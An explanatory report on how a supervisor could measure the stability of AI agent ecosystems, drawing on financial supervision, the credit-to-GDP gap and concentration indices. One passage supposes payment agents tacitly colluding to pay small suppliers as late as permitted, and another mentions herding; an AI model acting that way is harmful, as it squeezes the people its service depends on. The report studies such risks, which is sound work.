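# Measuring the stability of AI agent ecosystems: indicators and tolerances

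## What a supervisor would need to measure, and why

Measuring the stability of an AI agent ecosystem means estimating how easily a large population of AI agents could fail together, and how much harm this would cause the people who rely on them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending payments or changing code, with limited human direction. Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that the user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means, uses software tools or other AIs, and acts directly on outside systems.

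An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents that act on one another or depend on the same models, tools and infrastructure. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large pre-trained model that many agents and applications share. In a small hypothetical ecosystem, 1,000 agents process payments for businesses. Of these, 450 run on model 1, 300 on model 2 and 250 on model 3. Models 1 and 2 run in cloud A's data centres, and model 3 runs on cloud B.

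Suppose each agent is out of action on one day in a hundred. If the agents fail independently, about ten are down on an average day, and almost never more than twenty. If instead every failure comes from the underlying model, and each model goes down on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten, but on roughly one day in a hundred 450 businesses cannot pay anyone. A business could not detect the difference by checking its own agent, because in both cases the agent works 99 days out of 100.

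Systemic risk is the risk that a failure disrupts a whole system and the services it provides, not only the party where it began. Macroprudential supervision aims at the safety of the system as a whole, while microprudential supervision looks at each firm by itself. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue that agents need macroprudential supervision. They prove a general version of the 450-agent problem: when a fleet shares one foundation model, adding agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. They describe the paper's numbers as illustrative, so the proof describes the shape of the risk but not its size in any real deployment.

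### From an objective to something observable

Lawmakers who want someone to protect a system usually begin with a broadly worded duty. The UK's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee responsible for the financial system as a whole, has a statutory duty to act "with a view to contributing to" the Bank's financial stability objective (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). The committee was more specific in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (Bank of England, 2026), which says the system should be able to "absorb rather than amplify shocks" and serve households and businesses.

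That is a sensible aim, but nobody could use the sentence to establish whether the committee had succeeded in a given year. A year without a crisis may reflect a sturdy system or a lucky one, and Britain's record is consistent with both. British finance has had plenty of operational trouble, including a botched IT migration at the bank TSB in 2018 and ransomware attacks on several suppliers since, but none of it has yet caused financial instability.

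An objective becomes checkable once someone ties it to quantities that people can observe. The chain has six links, here with the invented ecosystem as the example:

1. The law gives an objective to a supervisor, the public body that would monitor the ecosystem and act on what it finds.
2. The supervisor names the services that must continue. Here there is one: business payments leave on the day they are due.
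3. The supervisor works out what could interrupt the service. A vulnerability is a standing feature of a system that makes a shock do more damage, such as 450 agents on one model. A disruption is the interruption itself, for instance an afternoon on which those agents stop paying.
4. For each of these the supervisor picks indicators. An indicator is a regularly measured quantity that tells the supervisor about a vulnerability or a disruption.
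5. The supervisor sets limits in advance. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the supervisor should look closer or act. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to a service that the supervisor judges tolerable, stated as a length of time and, where useful, a volume.
6. When an indicator crosses a limit, something happens. The supervisor might ask businesses to arrange a second model, order a test, or publish its reasons for doing nothing.

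A supervisor who skips the second link will tend to measure whatever is readily available, such as the number of agents or their scores on capability tests, which reveal little about whether suppliers get paid. If the supervisor skips the fifth link, nobody is obliged to respond. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that AI policy in general has the latter problem, because people have put far more work into discovering dangerous capabilities than into ensuring that discoveries lead to action. He sees the same gap in banking regulation before 2008.

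### Build-up and disruption

The third link involves both vulnerabilities and disruptive events, which need different measurements. The supervisor uses indicators of build-up to track vulnerabilities in calm periods, and measures of disruption to assess an event while it is happening and afterwards.

The best-known indicator of build-up in finance is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Several researchers have proposed counterparts for AI. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for AI laboratories. Each model's score is the computing power behind it multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it reaches. The index is the recent rate of change of that score across the largest laboratories, with capability tests added as faster signals.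 Officials would have to respond to the index in public but could use their judgement. Because it covers only the systems that laboratories run internally, it would miss the 1,000 payment agents.

The AI Monoculture Index in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a modelling paper on financial markets, is closer to the payment case. It is the product of three estimated quantities, one of which measures how similar the models in use are. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) examines an earlier stage, whether trading systems learn to represent markets in the same way. In its model, instability begins well before the agents are nearly identical, which suggests that a supervisor who waits for near-identity would act too late. Both results depend on their models' assumptions.

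Build-up and disruption can also move in opposite directions, which is the main practical reason to measure them separately. Suppose model 1 has the fewest outages and all 1,000 businesses move to it. The disruption record improves every month because small failures become rarer, but the ecosystem gets closer to the point where one fault stops every payment. A supervisor with a single blended score could easily mistake this for progress.

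Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot lower the shared part of the risk, and that only structural steps taken beforehand can, above all limiting how much depends on any single foundation model. Their result concerns irreversible harm and assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is probably too strong for payments, since a bank can sometimes hold or recall a suspect transfer. Their point about timing still holds, because outage records show a dependence only after it has done damage, whereas an indicator of growing dependence can prompt a structural change while there is still time to make one.

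### The chain in British financial supervision

The FPC applied most of this chain to operational failures, such as cyber-attacks and broken IT systems, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). It starts from the services the financial system provides to everyone else and names three as vital: making and settling payments, channelling savings into loans and investment, and insuring against risk. Firms that matter for UK financial stability should consider these vital services when they decide which of their own services are important.

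The committee then separates weaknesses inside a firm, which the firm must fix, from four vulnerabilities that exist only in the system as a whole. One is interconnectedness, and the complexity and opacity it brings. Outsourcing ties firms together in ways that few of them can see, and a step that protects one firm can disrupt another.

Concentration means that many firms rely on a few providers, and it does more harm when those firms have few substitutes. In November 2023, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a broker that clears trades in US government bonds. The wider impact was limited because traders could route their trades elsewhere.

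The committee's third vulnerability, correlation, arises when a single problem can affect many firms at once, as when attackers exploited the widely used SolarWinds software in 2020. The committee mentions shared AI models as a possible future case. It also describes a less obvious form, in which many firms rely on the same backup and it cannot serve them all. In the payment ecosystem, this would happen if model 1 failed and all 450 of its agents switched to model 2, whose provider had planned for 300.

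The last of the four is system-wide dependence on data. Firms that cannot access their data, or no longer trust it, may stop transacting altogether.

Only one of the vital services has a numerical limit. The FPC expects the financial system to be able to make critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. In 2024 it was still considering whether to set impact tolerances for anything else. It describes the four vulnerabilities through cases, without thresholds, so the British chain is precise about the services and about disruption to one of them, but less precise about how vulnerabilities build up.

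The link between measurement and action also varies. After 5.2 million Visa transactions failed in June 2018, the Bank used its legal powers to make Visa Europe carry out the recommendations of an independent review. The government has been slower to use its powers over the technology suppliers that banks share. Ministers can designate such suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under the regulators' rules, but in April 2026 the government had yet to designate any and expected its first decisions within the year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In March 2026 the FPC asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets because risks could grow quickly as firms expand their use of it.

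### Which features of AI feed which risks

The FPC's account is about operational failure in general. For AI in particular, the most systematic mapping comes from a report that the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's macroprudential body for finance, published in December 2025. In it, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list five sources of systemic risk:

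- liquidity mismatches, where institutions fund assets that are hard to sell with money that can leave at once;
- common exposures, where many parties face the same shock;
- interconnectedness, a web of links along which losses travel;
- lack of substitutability, where a critical service has very few suppliers;
- leverage, meaning heavy reliance on debt, which amplifies booms and busts.

Cecchetti and colleagues ask whether each of eleven existing features of AI creates or amplifies each of these five sources of risk. Monitoring challenges, the difficulty that users and authorities have in seeing what AI systems are doing, contribute to all five. Concentration among AI providers contributes to four, as does model uniformity, the use of similar models by many institutions. Untested legal status and complexity contribute to one each. In a shorter policy note, they reduce the list to monitoring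 challenges, concentration, model uniformity, overreliance and speed.

The mapping records expert judgements about which links exist. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that it does not measure the intensity of those links, so a feature that feeds two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one that feeds four. The mapping is useful for deciding where to look, but it is a poor basis for ranking features by danger.

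Reed and colleagues reach a similar list through legal analysis. They single out correlated behaviour, dependence on a few cloud and model providers, and failures of coordination between agents as systemic risks. They go too far, however, in treating correlated behaviour as new because among humans it is "always intentional". Cecchetti and colleagues note that risk managers learn from the same textbooks and that the top four vendors of risk-management systems already hold more than half of that market. The resulting similarity is unintended and predates the agents, so a useful indicator has to show how much correlation the agents add.

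### Four candidate measures

Two of the ESRB's five sources, liquidity mismatch and leverage, are features of balance sheets, which agents don't have. The other three also apply to agents, and each suggests something a supervisor could count.

Because models and the clouds they run on can be hard to substitute, a supervisor would need to measure the concentration of model dependence, which is how much of the ecosystem relies on each model and each cloud. Because agents can share common exposures, a supervisor would also need to measure correlated failure, which is how much more often agents fail at the same time or in the same way than independent agents would. Low concentration does not rule out correlated failure. Three models from three companies may have learned from much the same data and make the same mistakes, in which case the ecosystem would fail together even if its shares were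 evenly spread.

Lack of substitutability and interconnectedness both describe how risk builds up before an event. During an event, lack of substitutability prolongs the disruption because businesses with no alternative must wait, so the natural measure is outage duration. Interconnectedness lets failures spread in a cascade, a chain in which earlier failures cause later ones. The size of a cascade is the number of agents that fail in it.

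| Measure | Describes | What it would answer for the 1,000 payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of model dependence | Build-up | What share of the agents would stop if model 1 stopped, or cloud A? |
| Correlated failure | Build-up | When an agent on model 1 mishandles an invoice, how often does one on model 3 mishandle it too? |
| Outage duration | Disruption | How long do due payments wait before they flow again? |
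| Cascade size | Disruption | How many agents fail because another agent failed first? |

These four leave out much of what typologies of multi-agent risk cover. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and adds seven risk factors, including network effects and destabilising dynamics. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) focuses on emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody could deduce from the parts. It identifies 17 risks in seven categories, drawing on earlier literature and two constructed scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. These risks are possibilities, and the paper does not estimate how often they occur.

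Some of the 17 would show up in the four measures. Herding, in which different agents converge on the same harmful behaviour, would appear as correlated failure, and strong coupling between agents would probably appear in the size of cascades. Others would not appear. If the payment agents drifted, without any agreement, into always paying small suppliers on the last permitted day, no agent would have failed and no payment would be late, yet thousands of small firms would be short of cash. Darius and colleagues call this tacit collusion, and have a separate entry for discriminatory allocation of resources. The four measures track whether a service continues, so a supervisor would need other indicators to tell whether it treats people well.

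Confidence is missing too, and the FPC thinks an operational disruption is most likely to lead to financial instability through a loss of confidence. Businesses that read about a fault in model 1 might switch off agents on models 2 and 3 as a precaution. The outage would then grow without any further technical failure, and a cascade count limited to agents brought down by other agents would not include that growth.

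### What finance lends, and where it stops fitting

Most of the models for this work come from finance, because financial supervisors have had to turn a vague duty towards a whole system into numbers, and because parts of the mathematics transfer to agents. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the exposure they would lose, and the size of the exposure. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its blast radius, meaning how far the harm reaches. The standard explanation for many small loans going bad together is that a common factor, the economy, affects all the borrowers. The same explanation applies to agents, with their shared foundation model as the common factor.

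The bank supervisor's other tools fit AI agents less well. Bank capital is money held against losses, and it works because the losses are also in money and later inflows can make them good. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent for agents in general, because nothing set aside in advance restores a deleted record or recalls leaked data. The problem is smaller for payment agents, since much of the harm they could do is financial and money can compensate for it. Even so, the ecosystem has no balance sheet from which to calculate a ratio, so the supervisor has to count agents, models and hours instead.

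The borders of an agent ecosystem are also unclear. A bank supervisor has a list of banks, but a single payment agent involves a developer who trained the model, one or more companies that adapted it, a business that uses it and a supplier waiting for the money. Reed and colleagues point out that none of them sees the whole chain. Cecchetti and colleagues add that AI providers fall outside the remit of financial supervisors, and that most are based outside the EU. A payments supervisor might therefore have authority over the banks that receive the agents' instructions but not over the company whose model generated them.

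Credit booms build over years, so quarterly statistics suit them, but AI ecosystems can change faster. Mehta would judge AI indicators against a window of a few weeks to a few quarters, to match how fast capabilities change. In the payment ecosystem, one update to model 1 could alter the behaviour of 450 agents overnight, and the market shares a supervisor measured in January might no longer describe the agents operating in June.

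The most awkward difference is that agent ecosystems lack a record of crises. Economists can look back at decades of banking crises and check whether the credit-to-GDP gap rose before them. Even finance has little evidence on operational failures, since none has yet destabilised the British financial system. Large populations of agents have hardly any history.

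## Checking that an indicator gives warning: the credit-to-GDP gap

When economists tested which statistics had moved before past banking crises, the credit-to-GDP gap performed best. In 2010 it became the reference measure for an international rule on how much capital banks should hold. Its formula is public, its misses are on record and critics have challenged it in detail, so it is a good case for judging how far to trust an early-warning indicator.

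### Computing the gap

The method comes from *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), published by the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards.

Each quarter, the national authority calculates the credit that households and non-financial businesses owe as a percentage of GDP. The committee wanted a broad count of credit, covering loans from banks and other lenders, bonds, and borrowing from abroad, because a bank can suffer in a credit bust even if other lenders caused the boom. The count excludes government debt because it tends to rise in recessions, and including it weakens the warning.

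The ratio is hard to judge by itself, since credit tends to outgrow GDP as a country's financial system develops. The authority therefore compares it with the country's own long-run trend, using the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool for drawing a smooth line through a bumpy series. If cₜ is the ratio in quarter t and μₜ is the trend, the filter picks the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

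Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight on the second sum. At zero, the trend would copy the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study business cycles in quarterly data normally use 1,600. The Basel method uses 400,000, roughly 4⁴ × 1,600, which corresponds to a credit cycle four times as long as the business cycle. This makes the trend very stiff. If its slope changes by a tenth of a point in one quarter, the total rises by 4,000, as much as if the trend had missed the data by 63 points in a single quarter.

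The filter is also one-sided, meaning that it uses only data up to the quarter whose trend it estimates. The authority reruns it every quarter and keeps only the last point of each trend. The gap is the ratio minus that point. An ordinary two-sided filter would draw the trend for 1988 using figures from 1989 onwards, which nobody had in 1988.

The gap then feeds into a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, extra loss-absorbing capital that banks build up in good times so that they can use it in bad ones. The guide gives the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. It is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, 2.5 per cent from 10 points upwards, and rises in a straight line in between:

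buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A country with a GDP of 1,000 billion and private credit of 1,680 billion has a credit-to-GDP ratio of 168 per cent. If the trend is 160 per cent, the gap is 8 percentage points and the guide gives 2.5 × 6 ÷ 8 = 1.875 per cent. A bank with 200 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need an extra 3.75 billion of capital.

The committee chose the limits of 2 and 10 points by looking at past crises. It wanted the gap to pass the lower limit two or three years before a crisis, because banks get up to a year to raise the money, but to stay below it in normal times. It wanted the upper limit low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. In its worked example for the UK, the gap was −7.3 points at the start of 1999. It first passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006, a year before the date the committee gives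 for the start of the British crisis. On these figures, the guide would have worked almost exactly as intended, though the UK was among the cases the committee used to set the limits.

### Testing it against past crises

*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) was the fullest early test. Its three authors were economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks. They collected quarterly data on 36 countries, going back to 1960 where possible, and dated 49 banking crises, but had enough data to compute the gap for only 36 of those crises. The Basel Committee had already made its choice based on an earlier paper from the same group.

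They tried a range of thresholds for each candidate indicator and counted an alarm as correct if a crisis began within the next three years. They used a window because they thought an indicator could show growing weakness but not when a crisis would begin. They ignored the two years after a crisis began, since there is no point in predicting a crisis that has already started.

An indicator can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a crisis, or it can raise a false alarm in a calm period. The noise-to-signal ratio combines the two: it is the share of calm periods with a false alarm divided by the share of crises caught, so lower is better. Drehmann and colleagues looked for the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of crises. Some of the results were:

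| Indicator | Threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 8 points | 69% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Property price growth | 7% | 68% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Credit growth | 12% | 67% | 22% | 0.33 |
| Money growth | 14% | 70% | 37% | 0.53 |
| GDP growth | 3.5% | 90% | 54% | 0.60 |

Bank profits and bank losses did even worse, with ratios above 0.70. GDP growth did badly because many crises happen without a slowdown beforehand, and the financial cycle is longer than the business cycle.

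The gap clearly performed best, but it still missed 12 of the 36 crises. The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the indicators had data for different sets of crises. When Drehmann and colleagues restricted the test to periods with complete data, which left 18 crises, money growth did almost as well as the gap. On the full data, money growth's ratio more than tripled, so 18 crises were evidently too few to show whether an indicator was good or had done well by chance.

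Part of the gap's success comes from tuning, and an indicator usually performs better on the data used to tune it than on later data. With λ at 1,600, the gap's best ratio was 0.30, and a straight-line trend fitted to the last 15 years gave 0.22. The economists had a reason to assume a long cycle, since crises in their sample occurred about once every 20 to 25 years, but they also knew that a λ of 400,000 performed best on the crises they were testing.

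### Why the lowest ratio may not be the best choice

Suppose a supervisor must choose between two thresholds for the same indicator. The low threshold catches 90 per cent of crises and gives false alarms in 30 per cent of calm periods. The high threshold catches 60 per cent and gives false alarms in 8 per cent. The noise-to-signal ratios are 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33 for the low threshold and 0.08 ÷ 0.60 = 0.13 for the high one.

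On the ratio alone, the high threshold looks much better. But in 100 periods, of which 10 come just before a crisis and 90 are calm, the low threshold would miss one of the ten and give 27 false alarms, while the high threshold would miss four and give about seven false alarms. Choosing the low threshold therefore avoids three missed crises but adds roughly 20 false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a crisis does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

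The ratio cannot settle this because it does not account for the costs or the rarity of crises. It can even improve when an indicator gives fewer warnings and misses more crises. In the tests by Drehmann and colleagues, raising the threshold for the gap from 10 to 14 points improved the ratio from 0.16 to 0.13, while the share of crises caught fell from 67 to 42 per cent. Their rule that an indicator must catch two thirds of crises excludes the higher threshold, but two thirds is a convention, which they adopted because nobody can observe how policymakers weigh missed crises against false alarms.

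Later work by the same group avoids this problem when comparing indicators. It plots the share of crises caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The area shows which indicator is more informative over the whole range of preferences, but the supervisor must still choose a threshold, which requires estimating the costs.

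### A different indicator once the crisis starts

The buffer is only useful if banks can draw on it when losses arrive, and the gap is a poor guide to when to release it. In the Basel Committee's figures for the UK, the gap kept rising after the crisis began, from 14 points in the third quarter of 2007 to 23.8 at the start of 2009. A rule that set the buffer mechanically from the gap would have kept it at its maximum while banks were in the worst trouble.

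This happens because companies in difficulty draw on credit lines that banks have already promised them, so credit keeps growing for a while. GDP falls at the same time, which pushes the ratio up further.

Drehmann and colleagues therefore ran a separate test for the release of the buffer, in which a signal had to come within about three months of the start of the crisis. None of the economic or banking statistics caught as many as two thirds of crises. The most useful was a fall in credit growth below 8 per cent, which occurred at the start of just over 40 per cent of crises and gave few false alarms. Credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to companies rather than governments, rose sharply when crises began. They exceeded 2 percentage points in three of the four crises with data, but the noise-to-signal ratio was 1.11, which means this signal was more frequent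 in calm periods than in crises.

Four crises are too few to conclude much about spreads. There is better evidence for the broader finding that a quantity that builds up over years is unlikely to jump on the day a crisis begins. Drehmann and colleagues concluded that decisions to release the buffer would have to rely on judgement even more than decisions to build it.

### The main criticisms

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) makes the most damaging criticism of the gap. It uses 63 successive data releases to rebuild the US gap as officials would have seen it at the time, and compares this with the gap calculated once later years are known. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Few of them came from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. They came mainly from the end of the trend line, which shifts as new quarters are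 added. This makes the gap unreliable for the latest quarter, which is the only one officials can act on.

They then considered how much these errors might reduce lending. In the fourth quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, several versions of the gap were high enough in real time to call for a buffer, but looked unremarkable in hindsight. A buffer of up to 2 per cent, with some margin for caution, would have left American banks between $1 billion and $67 billion short of capital, depending on the quarter and the assumptions. Earlier studies had found that banks cut lending by $1.50 to $1.86 for each dollar of capital they were short. At the upper rate, the largest shortfall implies about $125 billion less lending, in an economy still recovering from the 2001 recession. This figure is rough because those studies looked at capital shortfalls in general, not at new requirements.

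Drehmann and colleagues replied that no official could have the later data, and that the only fair question is whether the real-time gap gives warning. They recomputed the gap with a two-sided filter, which uses the whole history. This version did no better than the real-time gap across all 36 crises, with a best ratio of 0.17 against 0.16, and only slightly better on the smaller sample.

This is a good reply on warning but a weaker one on the size of the buffer, because the Basel guide also uses the gap to set that size. If officials see a gap of 8 points that is later revised to 3, the guide will have set the buffer at 1.875 per cent when the revised figure would have justified about 0.3 per cent. The American warnings may also not have been false. The US did have a crisis in 2007, but a test with a three-year window counts a warning from 2001 or 2003 as an error.

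In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), Drehmann and Tsatsaronis examined objections to the gap, several of which concern artefacts of the filter. One is that the trend depends on where the data start, which matters most for countries with short records. They generated 100 artificial credit histories and computed the gap for each with and without the first five years. After ten years the median difference was under half a percentage point, but for many of the series it was still several points. The resulting buffer was usually the same by then, so they recommended using the gap only where at least ten years of data exist.

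Sudden jumps in the data distort the gap for longer. When Japan changed the way it compiled its credit statistics in 1998, the ratio moved by about 10 points at once. In a simulation of a jump that size, the effect on the gap took more than 20 years to disappear. Officials have to correct the data for such breaks before they run the filter.

Long booms create the opposite problem, because the trend gradually catches up with the ratio. According to Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), the Dutch gap gave a warning from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. In the Basel Committee's 2010 figures, however, the gap was near 20 points in the year before the crisis. The figures probably differ because the committee counted mainly bank credit for the Netherlands, while Drehmann and Tsatsaronis used a wider total. If so, whether the gap gave warning of the crisis depended on how credit was defined.

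The gap's record also varies between countries. In the year before the crises of 2007 and 2008, it averaged −11 points in Germany, −6 in Japan and about 1 in Switzerland. German and Swiss banks had lost money largely on lending abroad, notably to Americans, which a measure of domestic credit cannot capture. Weighting each country's gap by where its banks lend gave better warning for both. Emerging economies are a harder case, since fast credit growth there can simply mean that more people have gained access to banks. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis extended the test to 53 countries and found that the gap still gave some warning in emerging economies, but beyond three years ahead it was barely better than chance. They attribute this to the small number of crises in that group, at most ten. That may be right, but with so few crises they also cannot show that the gap works well there.

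Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six proposed indicators, including the gap, in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The gap was the best single indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did better. Combinations of indicators did better than any single one. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis still defend the gap because most countries have the data, the signal is steady, and officials can explain it to banks and the public. They are therefore defending it as a good common starting point rather than as the best available forecast.

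### The later record and current use

New evidence on the gap accumulates slowly because crises are rare. The BIS's *Early warning indicators* (2016) put Canada, China and Turkey above the 10-point threshold, along with a group of six Asian economies taken together. Neither Canada nor China had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. Turkey had a currency crisis in 2018 that strained its banks. These readings look more like false alarms than successes, but three countries are too few to overturn a result drawn from 36 crises, and stricter regulation after 2008 may have prevented some trouble.

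The BIS also wrote that serious banking strains had followed two thirds of all past readings above the threshold. But the 2011 tests it cited showed that two thirds of crises had such a reading beforehand, which is a different claim. A rough calculation shows how much the two shares can differ. If a crisis begins once every 100 quarters, 12 of those quarters fall in the three years before it and the test ignores the eight that follow it, which leaves 80 calm quarters. With false alarms in 11 per cent of calm quarters, about nine of them will have readings above the threshold. The gap catches only two thirds of crises, so even if it stays above the threshold for all 12 quarters before each of those, it gives an average of eight correct readings per crisis. Slightly fewer than half of the high readings would then come before a crisis.

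The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), part of a consolidated set of guidelines published in January, still requires national authorities to calculate the gap and publish it regularly. They do not have to let it dominate their decisions, and they may add any other measure that makes sense for their country if they explain what they used. The committee repeats its 2010 warning that the gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and tells authorities to be wary when the gap rises only because GDP has fallen. EU law similarly requires a buffer guide every quarter as a reference for the authority's own judgement.

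The biggest change since 2010 concerns shocks that no credit indicator could predict. During the Covid-19 crisis, which was not caused by a credit boom, many countries released their buffers. This was the first time authorities had used the tool widely in a downturn. Under the 2026 guidelines, authorities may keep a buffer in place even when risks look normal, so that they can release it if a sudden shock arrives. This option is a sensible response to an indicator that misses some crises, because protection no longer depends entirely on the warning.

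### What an AI indicator can copy

The easiest feature of the credit-to-GDP gap to copy is its open definition. The Basel Committee published the formula, the data sources and a quarter-by-quarter worked example for the UK, so anyone can repeat the calculation and dispute the result. A supervisor of the 1,000 payment agents could likewise publish which agents it counts, what it means for an agent to depend on model 1, and the date of the reading. The Dutch case is a reason to settle these definitions carefully, because a small difference in coverage could decide whether the indicator gives a warning.

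A supervisor can also publish what it knows about the indicator's errors and use judgement alongside the number, with a duty to explain its decisions either way. When it reconstructs past readings, it should use only the information it had at the time. Otherwise the indicator will seem more reliable than it was.

The trend in the credit-gap formula may not be worth copying. Suppose model 1's share of the payment agents rose by exactly one percentage point a month for 18 months, from 27 to 45 per cent. A trend fitted to that series would be a straight line through every point, so the gap would be zero throughout, even though the number of businesses that an outage of model 1 would stop had risen from 270 to 450. Subtracting a trend makes sense for credit because some growth in credit is healthy. There seems to be no equivalent reason to ignore a steady rise in dependence on one model, so the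 level of the share is probably the better indicator. Eighteen months of data is also far less than the ten years that the credit gap needs.

A supervisor cannot copy the test against decades of crises. If the payment ecosystem has never had a crisis, the supervisor can count how often an indicator gave an alarm in calm months, but it cannot calculate the share of crises caught, which is the denominator of the noise-to-signal ratio. It also cannot estimate how rare crises are, so it cannot tell what proportion of its alarms are likely to be correct.

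Any one country has had few crises, so economists pooled data from many countries. AI supervisors could pool sectors or countries too, but the same few models may serve all of them, so a single fault could cause a dozen failures that amount to one event. Finance has a milder version of this problem, because nine of the 24 crises that the Basel Committee used to set its limits began in 2007 or 2008. For agents, supervisors will have to use scenarios and simulations for much of the evidence that bank regulators took from history, and they will have to set the first thresholds largely by judgement.

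## Measuring dependence on a few model providers

A supervisor can measure dependence on suppliers without data on past crises, because it only needs to know which suppliers the agents rely on today. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to decide which layer of the supply chain to count, what to calculate shares of, and whose agents to include. Supervisors who decide differently can report very different levels of concentration for the same ecosystem.

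### Choosing what to count

Every agent depends on a chain of suppliers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mainly cloud services), training data, foundation models, and the applications that people use. The Board considers chips the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies also control cloud services.

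The layer to measure depends on which failure worries the supervisor. If the leading chip maker stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a shortage of capacity would develop slowly. If a cloud fails, the agents running on it stop within minutes. A faulty model may be harder to notice, because its agents can keep running while they pay the wrong invoices. A bug in an application affects only the agents built with it, but if hundreds of businesses buy the same product, they share a dependency even when the product offers a choice of models. A supervisor who wants payments to leave on time would probably start with models and clouds, and look at chips mainly to judge whether rival suppliers could expand.

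A provider's share can be measured by agents, usage, spending or critical services. Counting agents gives every business equal weight, however much it pays out. Providers usually record usage in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. A provider's share of tokens can rise just because its newest model writes longer reasoning for each task, even if it serves no more businesses.

Measuring dependence by spending gives extra weight to expensive models and can miss models that businesses run on their own computers. It can also be unclear whether to count a payment toward the model developer or the cloud company. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models partly through the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and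 passes on the rest. A careless count could therefore include the same payment twice.

The share of critical services best matches what the supervisor wants to know, but it is the hardest to calculate. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal duties. Whether a service meets that test varies from firm to firm and over time.

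The choice of population can also hide a problem. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 businesses supply hospitals, and all 60 use model 1. If 45 per cent of all the businesses use model 1, a supervisor who publishes only that overall share would miss the hospital suppliers' complete dependence on one model.

### Three measures of concentration

The top-three share is the combined share of the three largest suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they assess mergers, is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It ranges from close to zero, with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a single supplier. The effective number of suppliers is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would have the same HHI. This is because N equal suppliers each have a share of 100/N per cent, so their HHI is N × (100/N)² = 10,000/N.

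For the payment agents, the results are:

| | Models | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of agents | 45%, 30%, 25% | 75%, 25% |
| Top-three share | 100% | 100% |
| HHI | 2,025 + 900 + 625 = 3,550 | 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 |
| Effective number | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Dividing the HHI by 100 gives the average percentage of all agents that use the same model or cloud as an agent picked at random. This is 35.5 per cent for models and 62.5 per cent for clouds.

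The top-three share is useless for an ecosystem with only three models, where it is always 100 per cent, and it is imprecise in larger markets. Three suppliers with a combined 54 per cent could have 18 per cent each, or one could have nearly all of it. If the remaining suppliers are all tiny, the HHI would be about 970 in the first case and about 2,900 in the second, so the effective number of suppliers could be anywhere from 3.4 to about 10.

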